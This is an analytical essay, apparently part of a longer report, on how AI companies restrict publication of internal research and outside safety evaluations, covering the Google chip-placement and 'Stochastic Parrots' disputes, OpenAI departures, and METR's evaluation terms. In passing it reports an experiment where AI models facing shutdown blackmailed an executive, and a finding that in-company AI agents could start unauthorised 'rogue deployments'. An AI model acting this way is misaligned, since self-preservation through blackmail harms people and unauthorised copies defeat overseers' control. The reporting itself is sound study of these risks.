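In June 2021, Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie published a paper in *Nature* on designing computer chips with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Their program arranged a chip's large blocks, such as its memory, so that the wires between them were short and the chip ran fast, a task called macro placement. They reported that it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers in less than six hours.

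Satrajit Chatterjee, another Google researcher, worked with colleagues on a paper that challenged this result. They argued that older, simpler methods did as well or better. One was simulated annealing, which searches for a better layout by making random changes. Google refused to let them publish and fired Chatterjee in March 2022.

Ghahramani said Google had thoroughly vetted the *Nature* paper and stood by it, and had investigated the claims in the second paper and found that they did not meet its standards. Goldie accused Chatterjee of waging a misinformation campaign against her and Mirhoseini for years. Chatterjee sued, alleging that Google had dismissed him for objecting to what he considered fraudulent claims about the technology. A court could decide that employment case without settling which method places blocks better.

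Google may have been right about the paper. A comparison between algorithms is easy to get wrong, and an unfair one can damage colleagues who did nothing improper. But Google was judging a challenge to a result it had already promoted, and it had a commercial interest in the answer. Google could instead have let the critics submit their paper to a journal with a note that it disagreed. Independent reviewers could then have rejected the paper if it was as weak as Google thought.

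The dispute continued after Google refused the paper. In 2023 a group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, published an open reconstruction of Google's method. In most of the group's tests, simulated annealing or a commercial design tool did better. Kahng had praised the original work in *Nature* two years earlier, so it is hard to dismiss the group as hostile from the start.

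Google's researchers replied that the test was unfair. The San Diego group had not pre-trained the program on other chips, a step the *Nature* paper had treated as important, and had given it much less computing power. *Nature* looked into the criticism and in September 2024 published an addendum to the paper instead of retracting it. Google released a pre-trained version of the program, by then called AlphaChip, and said it had used the method in several generations of its own AI chips.

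Igor Markov, a chip-design specialist at Synopsys, published another long critique that November. Synopsys sells design software, so both sides had something to gain. Google's use of AlphaChip in real products is good evidence that the method is useful, but much weaker evidence that it beats the alternatives, because outsiders can't test other methods on the same confidential designs. A convincing comparison would use public chip designs, full pre-training and equal computing budgets. Google could have started the debate over such a comparison in 2022 by releasing the critical paper along with Google's objections to it.

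### OpenAI's advisers and economists

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for very capable AI, left in October 2024 and cited publishing restrictions as one reason. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that it was hard to publish on every topic that seemed important.

Brundage had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy and thought it reasonable for companies to have some limits, but he concluded that "the constraints have become too much". He did not accuse OpenAI of suppressing any particular finding. Adding more reviewers can be enough to make a policy researcher leave, because each department may have one fair objection, and a paper revised to satisfy all of them may have little substance left.

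Wired reported in December 2025 that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left as the company grew more reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left that September. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing rigorous analysis and serving as the company's advocacy arm.

OpenAI responded that it had expanded its economic research and hired its first chief economist, and that it was studying disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them, because it was releasing the technology itself.

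Kwon's point is sensible as a guide to what a company should do, but risky as a guide to what it should publish. If a company lets its economists describe job losses only once it has a remedy to announce, it will delay the findings that have no remedy, which are the ones governments most need to hear about early.

OpenAI had been less cautious in 2023, when its researchers and an academic co-author estimated that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about 19% of American workers. That was a forecast about a technology few businesses had adopted. By late 2025 OpenAI was selling to many employers, and a study that found job losses among its customers' staff would have been much more awkward. OpenAI would therefore have had a reason to become more cautious, but the reporting that it did rests mainly on people who were unhappy enough to leave or to talk to a journalist. Without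 a rejected draft, outsiders can't compare what these people wanted to publish with what OpenAI allowed.

### DeepMind and extinction risk

A company can also protect its reputation by avoiding a subject altogether. In September 2026, a former DeepMind spokesperson described silence at the company about the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Because the spokesperson's job was to deal with journalists, the account is better evidence of what DeepMind chose to say in public than of whether reviewers stopped any research paper.

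Senior DeepMind executives have spoken publicly about existential risk from AI. Demis Hassabis, then the company's chief executive, and Lila Ibrahim, another senior executive, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), a single sentence that ranks reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ibrahim told Fortune (2026) in August that the chance of such a disaster is "not zero" and that it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk".

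Fortune (2025) described a 145-page paper by DeepMind researchers, including co-founder Shane Legg, on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. The researchers expected that AGI could pose a risk of severe harm, and they gave the destruction of humanity as a clear example of such harm. But they did not explain specifically how AGI might cause extinction, and they wrote that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide whether less extreme harms count as severe.

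The former spokesperson's account can still be partly right. Signing one sentence that rival chief executives have also signed carries very little risk for a company, and Ibrahim declined to give a number beyond "not zero". A communications department could allow the signature and that answer, and still discourage staff from discussing how a disaster might happen or how likely they think it is.

According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote in a public post that the odds of human extinction within a decade are over 10%. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control. The post appeared weeks before a stock market launch that could value the company at $2 trillion, a time when few corporate lawyers would want an employee to say this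 publicly.

### Unflattering findings that companies published

If reviewers removed everything embarrassing, companies would not publish damaging research about their own products. They do, and some of it is very damaging.

In June 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI models worked as email assistants at a fictional company. Each model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of trials, as often as one of Google's models and more often than OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Anthropic used the word "blackmail", named its own product and listed it first, all choices that the lawyers Carlini described would have wanted to edit.

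OpenAI published a more legally risky figure that October. It estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time. Two months earlier, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's role. The decision to publish the estimate suggests that limiting legal exposure was not the company's only concern.

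In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic and two universities reported on about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which they had searched for cases where the chatbot might weaken people's judgement, for instance by confirming false beliefs. They found a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality in roughly one conversation in 1,300. Users also tended to rate the troubling conversations more highly than others, which is uncomfortable for a company that wants satisfied customers. Only Anthropic could have supplied the conversations, so if its reviewers had refused the paper, no outsider could have repeated the work.

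These publications disprove the simplest criticism, that companies release nothing unflattering, but other findings may still be missing. The blackmail happened in a fictional office and harmed no customers. OpenAI released its suicide figure while announcing improvements to how ChatGPT handles such conversations, so readers learned about the problem and the company's response together. The economists at OpenAI were complaining about research on harms for which the company had no response ready.

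Alarming findings can also be good advertising. Reporting that a model schemes against its owner makes the model sound powerful and the company sound honest. Axios notes that people widely took Hubinger's post for either a terrible communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Hubinger may have been sincere, but readers who suspect marketing will not learn much about publication review from the publication of a frightening result.

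Results that are merely embarrassing are better evidence that a company will publish unfavorable research. In September 2025, OpenAI published GDPval, a test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, in which professionals compared the models' work with that of human experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, ahead of OpenAI's own GPT-5. Graders judged Claude's work as good as or better than the experts' in just under half of the tasks. The result didn't make GPT-5 look dangerous or impressive, and it showed business customers that a competitor's product was better at office work. Google DeepMind reportedly blocked a very similar finding, that Gemini did worse than GPT-4.

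## The dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

The best-known case of publication review at an AI company is Google's attempt, in November 2020, to stop "Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the risks of large language models. Within three months Google had parted with both leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Google complained that the paper was submitted too late for a proper review and ignored relevant research. The emails and figures that became public during the dispute are enough to test both complaints.

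### What the authors argued

The paper's title is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and the authors were comparing a language model to a parrot that repeats phrases without knowing what they mean. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, started the project with Gebru. They and their co-authors did no new experiments. They surveyed other people's work, with 128 references, and drew four warnings from it, which MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* summarises from a draft that Bender supplied:

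- Training a large model takes so much electricity and money that mainly wealthy organisations benefit, while climate change hurts poor communities most.
- Text collected from the web contains racist and sexist language and includes little from people with poor internet access. Developers can't check a dataset for these problems if it is too large for anyone to document.
- Companies invest in models that manipulate language profitably without understanding it, which leaves less effort for models that might understand it or that need less data.
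- Fluent text fools people. It can spread misinformation, and a machine's mistakes can look like someone's real words. In 2017 Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", which led to his arrest.

None of this was very provocative by academic standards. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that Mitchell, a co-author, thought readers would find the paper boring, and that an academic who read the submitted version called it "middle of the road". But the paper mentioned Google's BERT model more than a dozen times. BERT was part of Google's search engine, which had just brought in $26.3 billion in a single quarter, according to Vice.

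### From first message to approval

In September 2020 Gebru asked Bender whether she had written anything on the ethics of the new language models. Bender had not, so they decided to write a paper together. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three others from her team, which made seven authors, five of them at Google. Simonite reports that 40 Google employees met that month to discuss the future of the technology and that Gebru's team was not invited.

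Several people in management knew about the paper early. Fortune (2020) reports that Gebru notified the public relations and policy staff at least two months before the submission deadline, but this seems inconsistent with the project starting in September and the deadline falling in early October. In her email, Gebru mentioned waiting two months for their comments, probably counting back from late November. In October she also told Jeff Dean, the head of research, who replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". Marian Croak, an executive on Google's top review council for AI projects, asked for a copy.

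Gebru told MIT Technology Review that the 30 or so researchers she chose to receive the draft came from four groups: people who build large language models, people who study bias in them, people who use them, and people likely to disagree with the paper. The authors collected the replies in a document and planned to address them before the final version, so they knew the draft that went to the conference was unfinished.

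Press accounts disagree about when Google approved the paper. VentureBeat and The Swaddle both cite an open letter by Gebru's colleagues, but VentureBeat dates the approval to September and The Swaddle to October. The Verge's *Timnit Gebru’s team at Google is going public with their side* (2020) gives the most exact account, reporting that Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and that it was approved shortly after midnight on 8 October. Vice gives the same dates. September is almost certainly a mistake, since Gebru and her co-authors had only begun work that month and Dean wrote that they had shared the paper one day before its deadline. After the approval, they submitted it to a conference on fairness and technology due to take place in March 2021.

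### The order to withdraw the paper

On Thursday 19 November, after six weeks with no apparent problem, Gebru received a calendar invitation with no subject for a meeting that afternoon. At the meeting, Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google's research division and the superior of Gebru's manager, told her to retract the paper or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. In the email that Platformer published, Gebru wrote that this deadline had "nothing to do with the conference process".

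Gebru remembers Kacholia saying that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's faults and told him to read it to Gebru but not to send it. Bengio read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's notes and memory, the document contained no requests for specific edits. It criticized "Stochastic Parrots" for treating some topics "casually" and painting too bleak a picture, and it claimed that Google had "engineered" all its uses of large language models to avoid the problems the paper described.

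That last complaint makes more sense as a defence of Google's products than as a scholarly criticism, and the reported involvement of product leaders supports that reading. A survey of a technology's risks can be accurate even if one company has avoided all of them. If Google had avoided them, its engineers could have explained how, and the paper could have cited the explanation.

Gebru spent the rest of the holiday writing a six-page reply, which she called "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google" because she still didn't know whose objections she was answering. She sent it to Kacholia on 27 November and asked how she might revise the paper. On 30 November, Kacholia wrote back asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or taken the names off.

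It remains unclear who made the original decision. Dean wrote that a team from several departments had reviewed the paper "as part of our regular process", but Gebru said she had never seen such a process. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review. Google later said its managers had been guarded about their feedback partly because they feared Gebru would spread it around the company. Some colleagues suspected that other responsible AI teams, with closer ties to Google's products, thought Gebru was intruding on their subject.

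### Was the paper late?

In his email to staff on 3 December, Dean put the procedural complaint first. He wrote that reviewers need two weeks but had only a day, and that "instead of awaiting reviewer feedback, it was approved for submission and submitted". He was right about the single day, but that sentence leaves out who approved the paper. Bengio and an expert in the subject had given the requested permission through Google's own system before the paper was submitted.

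Gebru's colleagues replied on 7 December with their open letter. They wrote that "there is no hard requirement" for two weeks' notice and that Google had applied its policy "unevenly and discriminatorily". They supported this with data from PubApprove. The Verge (2020) also reviewed the internal analysis behind the letter. Its two main figures measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures | What it says about the two-week rule |
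|---|---|---|
| Nearly half of papers, with a day's notice or less | How long before the deadline authors asked for review | Many authors gave far less than two weeks |
| 41% of approvals, after the deadline | When reviewers gave permission | Google often approved papers late, whether the author or the reviewer caused the delay |

The first figure counts directly against Dean's argument, because his rule is about notice. The second is weaker evidence against him, because a paper could arrive three weeks early and still be in the 41% if the reviewers were slow. But it suggests that Google's researchers often submitted papers to conferences before they had permission. Gebru's paper was among the nearly half that arrived at the last minute, but not among the 41%, since Google approved it in time.

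Together the figures make it hard to argue that a day's notice was unusual. They don't prove the letter's larger claim, that Google singled Gebru out. Proving that would require knowing how many other late papers Google approved and then recalled, and the published accounts of the letter don't include that number. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, thought he recognised the pattern. In a post that ACS (2020) reproduces, he wrote that the easiest way to discriminate is to make strict rules "then to decide when and for whom to enforce them".

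Google had also treated papers on fairness with extra caution before. Managers delayed its first paper on fairness in machine learning, published in 2016, for months while they debated whether the company should take up the subject at all. Mitchell's first publication at Google was about making smile-detection software work equally well for people of different races and genders. Simonite reports that she had chosen smiles partly because people like them, but still had to attend rounds of meetings with lawyers. Gebru said that public relations and policy staff had previously "watered down" her team's results, and she had expected them to ask for similar changes to "Stochastic Parrots".

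Even if the authors had broken the rule, that would be a poor reason for what Google did in November. A reviewer who gets a paper too late needs more time. Dean said reviewers needed two weeks, but by 19 November Google had had the paper for six weeks, and the final version was not due for more than another month.

### The 284-tonne estimate

Dean's scientific complaint was that "Stochastic Parrots" had "ignored too much relevant research". He gave two examples, one on reducing bias and one on energy. He wrote that the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later research "showing much greater efficiencies". He repeated this objection to the paper's third section so often that colleagues joked about putting it on his tombstone.

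One number in that part of the debate came from an earlier paper, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). It estimated that work on one language model had emitted the equivalent of 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, about as much as five American cars emit in their lifetimes.

The estimate was for a neural architecture search, in which software tries out many designs for a network to find a good one. Google researchers had used such a search to improve on the Transformer and had reported that it took 979 million training steps in all. Strubell and colleagues knew that a large Transformer needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps on a machine with eight graphics chips. They scaled this up:

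979,000,000 ÷ 300,000 × 84 hours = 274,120 hours

They then multiplied the hours by the machine's power consumption and by 1.58, to allow for cooling and other overheads in an average data centre. Finally they applied the average emissions of American electricity, 0.954 pounds per kilowatt-hour:

274,120 hours × 1.51543 kW × 1.58 = 656,347 kWh

656,347 kWh × 0.954 lb per kWh = 626,155 lb

The multiplication is correct, but the 84 hours should not be in it. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) explained that Google's researchers had run the search on a small "proxy" task and enlarged only the designs the search found. A step of the search therefore took much less computation than a step of training a large Transformer. This mistake alone made the estimate 18.7 times too high for an organisation with ordinary equipment. Google had also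 used its own efficient chips in an efficient data centre, which lowered the emissions further.

| | Strubell and colleagues' estimate | Patterson and colleagues' figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 656 MWh | 7.5 MWh | About 88 |
| Data-centre overhead | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.4 |
| Carbon dioxide per kWh | 0.433 kg | 0.431 kg | 1.0 |
| Total emissions | 284 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes | About 88 |

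Patterson and his co-authors, who included Dean, called the gap "nearly two orders of magnitude". The exact figure is a factor of 88, which is 18.7 for the proxy task multiplied by about 4.7 for Google's equipment. Lower overhead accounts for a factor of 1.4 within that 4.7, and the remaining factor of about 3.3 presumably comes mostly from the chips.

### What the authors could have known in October 2020

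Patterson and colleagues posted their correction in April 2021, six months after Google approved the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, and they cite no earlier correction. They acknowledge that the use of a proxy task "may not be obvious" from the paper on the search, though a specialist who read that paper closely might have spotted the problem. But nobody outside Google could have worked out the 3.2 tonnes, because there was too little public information on how much power Google's own chips used. Strubell and colleagues had left the carbon column blank for those chips for the same reason.

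People had publicly criticised the estimate before October 2020, but for a different reason. *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (January 2020) mentions "many researchers" who had objected that Strubell and colleagues assumed average American electricity, while Google claimed to run entirely on renewable energy. This difference turned out to matter very little, because each kilowatt-hour in the data centre where Google ran the search caused nearly the same emissions as the American average. If Gebru and Bender had added the best-known criticism of the estimate, they would have given readers the wrong reason to doubt it.

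Dean had a better case on efficiency in general. By the summer of 2020, researchers had published several ways to use computing more efficiently. Google's GShard, for example, is a translation system that uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each word. A survey of the drawbacks of large models ought to discuss such work. According to MIT Technology Review, the draft did mention several efforts to shrink models and reduce the computing they need, and argued that these efforts hadn't done enough. Dean could reasonably have found that too brief, but "disregarded" seems too strong.

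"Stochastic Parrots" depended little on the disputed figure of 284 tonnes. Three of its four warnings, about data, research priorities and deception, have nothing to do with carbon. The fourth assumes that training large models emits a lot of carbon, which was true of many of them. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, which OpenAI had released a few months before the dispute, emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the disputed figure. Using GPT-3 as the example would have made this warning more accurate and more alarming.

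GShard is a more serious problem for "Stochastic Parrots" than the faulty estimate. It had 619 billion parameters, three and a half times as many as GPT-3, but training it emitted less than five tonnes. Whether a model is "too big" for the environment therefore depends on its design and where the developer trains it, as well as on its size. Google was the organisation best placed to raise this objection in November 2020, because it had the measurements or could take them. A reviewer could have sent the authors the real numbers and asked for a paragraph on them, but Gebru heard instead that her paper was too bleak.

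### Is a missing reference a reason to stop a paper?

Dean wrote that Google aimed to "rival peer-reviewed journals" in how carefully it reviews research before publication. But Le Roux said that reviewers had always checked his papers for disclosure of sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". If he was right, Google judged Gebru's paper by a standard it did not usually apply.

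Google's standard has some merit in this case. Readers can use the data from an experiment even if the paper misses some related work. A survey has no data of its own, so leaving out studies that point the other way can distort its conclusion. "Stochastic Parrots" was a survey, and it was written in about five weeks. Readers might also assume that Google's staff know how Google's models work, so the company had a fair interest in whether a paper with five of its employees' names on it was accurate.

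A journal that finds a gap in the references normally asks the authors to fill it. Google's reviewers did not give the authors their objections in writing or a chance to revise. "This is not peer review," Gebru told MIT Technology Review. Bender said she was "very open to seeing what other references we ought to be including", and the conference was about to review the paper itself anyway.

People also disagree about which omissions matter. A researcher who builds language models may think a survey of their risks is incomplete without the latest methods for reducing bias, while one who studies discrimination may think those methods barely work and deserve only a sentence. Independent reviewers settle such questions imperfectly, but unlike Google, they don't sell the product under discussion. Google would have been asking its own researchers to add work that made its technology look better.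 In a public statement, Dean said that pointing out risks without also pointing out ways to reduce them "misses the mark". That is an opinion about what makes a paper useful, and many good papers describe problems that nobody has solved.

The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, which weakens Dean's claim that it fell below the bar for publication, though they may have seen a better version than he did. Dean's later paper is a good example of how scientists usually handle such disagreements. He and Patterson published their numbers, thanked Emma Strubell for suggestions that improved the work, and wrote that Bender and Gebru had raised "several legitimate issues".

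If the review was meant to protect Google's reputation, it failed. Copies of the draft circulated widely among researchers, many of whom found little to object to. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* later concluded that the paper "should not really have ruffled any feathers". In May 2021 Dean admitted that Google had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics.

### Fired, or resignation accepted

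On Tuesday 1 December, Gebru sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after she had time to prepare her team.

Gebru sent the second email to a mailing list for women and their allies at Google Brain, the laboratory where she worked. She accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they would change nothing.

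The next evening, 2 December, Gebru was on holiday in Texas when one of her staff wrote to ask whether she had resigned. She then found an email from Kacholia rejecting the conditions and saying, "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." Kacholia said this was because parts of Gebru's message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

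Gebru said Google had fired her. Dean told staff that the company had accepted "her decision to resign", and Google has kept to that account. That account has some basis, because Gebru had said in writing that she would leave if Google refused her terms. But she had proposed to leave later, on a date they had yet to agree on, and Google ended her employment at once. Kacholia also cited Gebru's conduct to justify the timing, as an employer would when explaining a dismissal. "Fired" is therefore the better description of how the job ended.

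Others close to the events agreed with Gebru that she had not resigned. Bengio, her manager, had not known of any resignation and said he was "stunned". Two weeks later, the rest of the team asked Google's leaders to stop calling her departure a resignation, which they described as "gaslighting", according to WCLK (2020). Vice reports that under California law, a worker who gives notice for a future date and is then sent away immediately counts as fired. The rule doesn't fit her case perfectly because she had not named a date, but the lack of a date also makes her email less of a resignation.

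The dispute over the paper is also hard to separate from Gebru's earlier conflicts with Google. For two years she had criticised the company's treatment of women and Black employees, and she had once hired lawyers in a dispute with it. One Google researcher told Simonite that Gebru's behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and that some colleagues avoided certain topics for fear of an argument with her. Other researchers said that managers often object to AI papers and that authors can usually work through the objections. Gebru did not get that chance, possibly more because of her history with management than because of anything in the paper. She doubted that the outcome was "just about this paper".

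### Mitchell's dismissal and the published paper

Mitchell had tried to save the paper by telling executives that publishing it would support Google's claim that it could police itself. After Gebru left, Mitchell criticised the company publicly and, according to people inside Google, wrote a program to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. On 20 January 2021 Google locked her out of its systems. It told Fortune (2021) that its security systems had detected someone copying thousands of files and sending them outside the company.

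Google fired Mitchell on 19 February for breaking its code of conduct and security policies. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Copying thousands of files is serious at any company, and a manager who didn't care about the paper could have fired her for it. Her case is therefore much weaker evidence about publication review than Gebru's, although she would have had little reason to collect the notes if Google had handled the paper differently.

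Around the time of Mitchell's dismissal, Dean told staff that Google had finished reviewing Gebru's exit, and said he was sorry the company had not handled it "with more sensitivity". He also promised researchers firmer guidance on Google's goals and priorities. A Google source later said that future work on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and from product teams, whose leaders were reportedly among those who had objected to Gebru's paper. Bengio left for Apple after 14 years working on AI at Google.

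"Stochastic Parrots" came out in March 2021 and listed four authors instead of seven: Bender, Gebru, the graduate student Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The three left off were other members of Gebru's team.

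## Company control over system cards and outside evaluations

Because Gebru worked at Google, the company could tell her to withdraw her paper or take its employees' names off. Outside evaluators are not employees of the companies whose models they test, but they usually have to sign a contract before they see anything private, and that contract can give the company similar power over what they publish. The company also fully controls the system card, the report it publishes with a model to describe the model's tests, abilities and risks. It chooses the tests, writes up the results and decides what to leave out, and no conference reviewer asks for missing experiments.

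### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other AI companies promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to disclose whether outsiders, such as government safety institutes, had helped to test them. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following March, it announced that the model beat its competitors by "meaningful margins" but published no model card, a document much like a system card. Three weeks later it published a six-page card, which an AI governance expert called "meager". A longer report appeared in late June, about three months after the public could first use the model.

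In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They also complained that the card lacked substantive detail about outside testing, and that Google would not confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the one from Seoul, and that outside testers rigorously checked its models. It added that the UK institute had tested Gemini 2.5.

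Google had called the March release a "preview" and promised the full report for the final version. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for reporting on a particular model and let companies withhold some sensitive commercial information, so Google could argue that it had kept to their wording. But a risk report is most useful before people start using a model, and the public had access to this one for three weeks before any card appeared. Commercial secrecy also doesn't explain well why Google left out the testers, since it named the UK institute to a journalist five months later.

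The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. That would close the preview loophole, but companies can still limit what they report in other ways. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. If a company promises to report on its frontier models but also decides which models count as frontier, it can skip a report without breaking the promise.

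### How an outside evaluation reaches the public

The best-documented evaluator is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Its work with AI companies usually goes through five steps:

1. The company gives access, which may mean early use of a model, internal documents or a desk in the office.
2. The evaluator agrees to keep what it learns confidential. METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was entirely under such agreements, and it had no right to tell outsiders what it had found. METR now sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing.
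3. The company reads a draft. It may point out mistakes, ask for changes or, under some contracts, refuse permission to publish.
4. The company marks what the evaluator must redact.
5. The evaluator publishes the report, or the company summarises it in the system card. OpenAI did the latter with METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, although METR also published its own account.

METR has disclosed its terms unusually often, which makes it possible to compare them:

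| METR's work | What METR could see | The company's rights over the text | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | The model, samples of its reasoning and written assurances from OpenAI | Approval of the whole post | Some reasoning samples, details of the assurances and background on an interim report |
| Report on four companies, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence | Approval of non-public evidence only | Not itemised |
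| Review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment, 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Study of faster research at Anthropic, 5 November 2026 | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR noted that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about GPT-5. Communications staff know little about whether a passage would help a competitor build a model, so their involvement suggests that OpenAI also cared about how the evaluation would look. Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in an online comment and wrote that none had affected METR's conclusions.

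In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for allowing more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report but, according to METR, "had no editorial control". The public report included an unflattering finding, that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (copies running without permission), though not to make them hard to shut down.

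The 20 October review stands out because Anthropic had the strongest rights in the table after OpenAI's but removed nothing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports minor changes after Anthropic's comments, mostly to wording, and no changes to its conclusions. But the reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" because they had relied only on Anthropic's own report. Two weeks later, Anthropic had weaker rights over METR's study of Anthropic's research but removed a great deal. Few redactions may therefore mean only that the evaluator saw little worth redacting.

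### What a critical review can change

Anthropic argues in its risk reports, which it publishes separately from its system cards, that the danger from its current models is low. METR reviewed the part of the February 2026 report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) reported that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

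Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

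METR published two versions of the review, one of the report as Anthropic first supplied it and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections, and told readers to prefer the first. This was a good decision because if METR had published only the second, readers would have seen a better report and a milder review without learning what Anthropic had originally considered good enough.

The second version also shows a limit of redaction rules, which is that a company writing its own report can leave evidence out without a visible redaction for readers to ask about. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic did not ask for comment on any specific redactions, though Anthropic's report relied heavily on evidence that was not public. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

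### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because findings might reveal trade secrets.

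Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, after they had made their public promises. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

The companies were especially worried about embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its unreleased models and could take what they learned to a rival. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators work, and another was to stop people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

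The second proposal is reasonable if it applies to individuals, since an evaluator who has just studied Anthropic's training plans shouldn't then advise OpenAI. If it applied to whole organisations, it could make comparisons like METR's four-company report impossible, and there are already few qualified evaluators. Having company staff observe the evaluators could do more damage, because an employee with doubts about a safety test may not mention them in front of a colleague who reports to management.

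Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models work. The first claim is hard to reconcile with METR's contract. Anthropic had already worked with METR on several reviews of its risk reports, yet a week after the Reuters article, Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic had held a veto over their review. Anthropic did not use the veto, so its reply described its practice more accurately than its contractual rights.

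An evaluator new to a company is the most likely to make mistakes, so the company has good reason to check its facts. But approval goes further than checking, and a new firm that hopes for more work has the most reason to please the company. Requiring approval for new evaluators in particular therefore serves readers badly. Anthropic named Accenture's AI arm, Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator in September. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic was paying for the work and acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

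OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed secret details, and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. However, the size of a cut is a poor guide to its importance, because removing even one number may leave a conclusion without support.

Reuters also saw a contract. According to Stan's paraphrase, laboratories already using the contract let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. That would be more freedom than either company offered in its replies, and more than METR had in any of the four cases above. Taken literally, the clause would defeat the purpose of a confidentiality agreement, so it probably has conditions that the paraphrase omits.

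### What Anthropic and METR agreed

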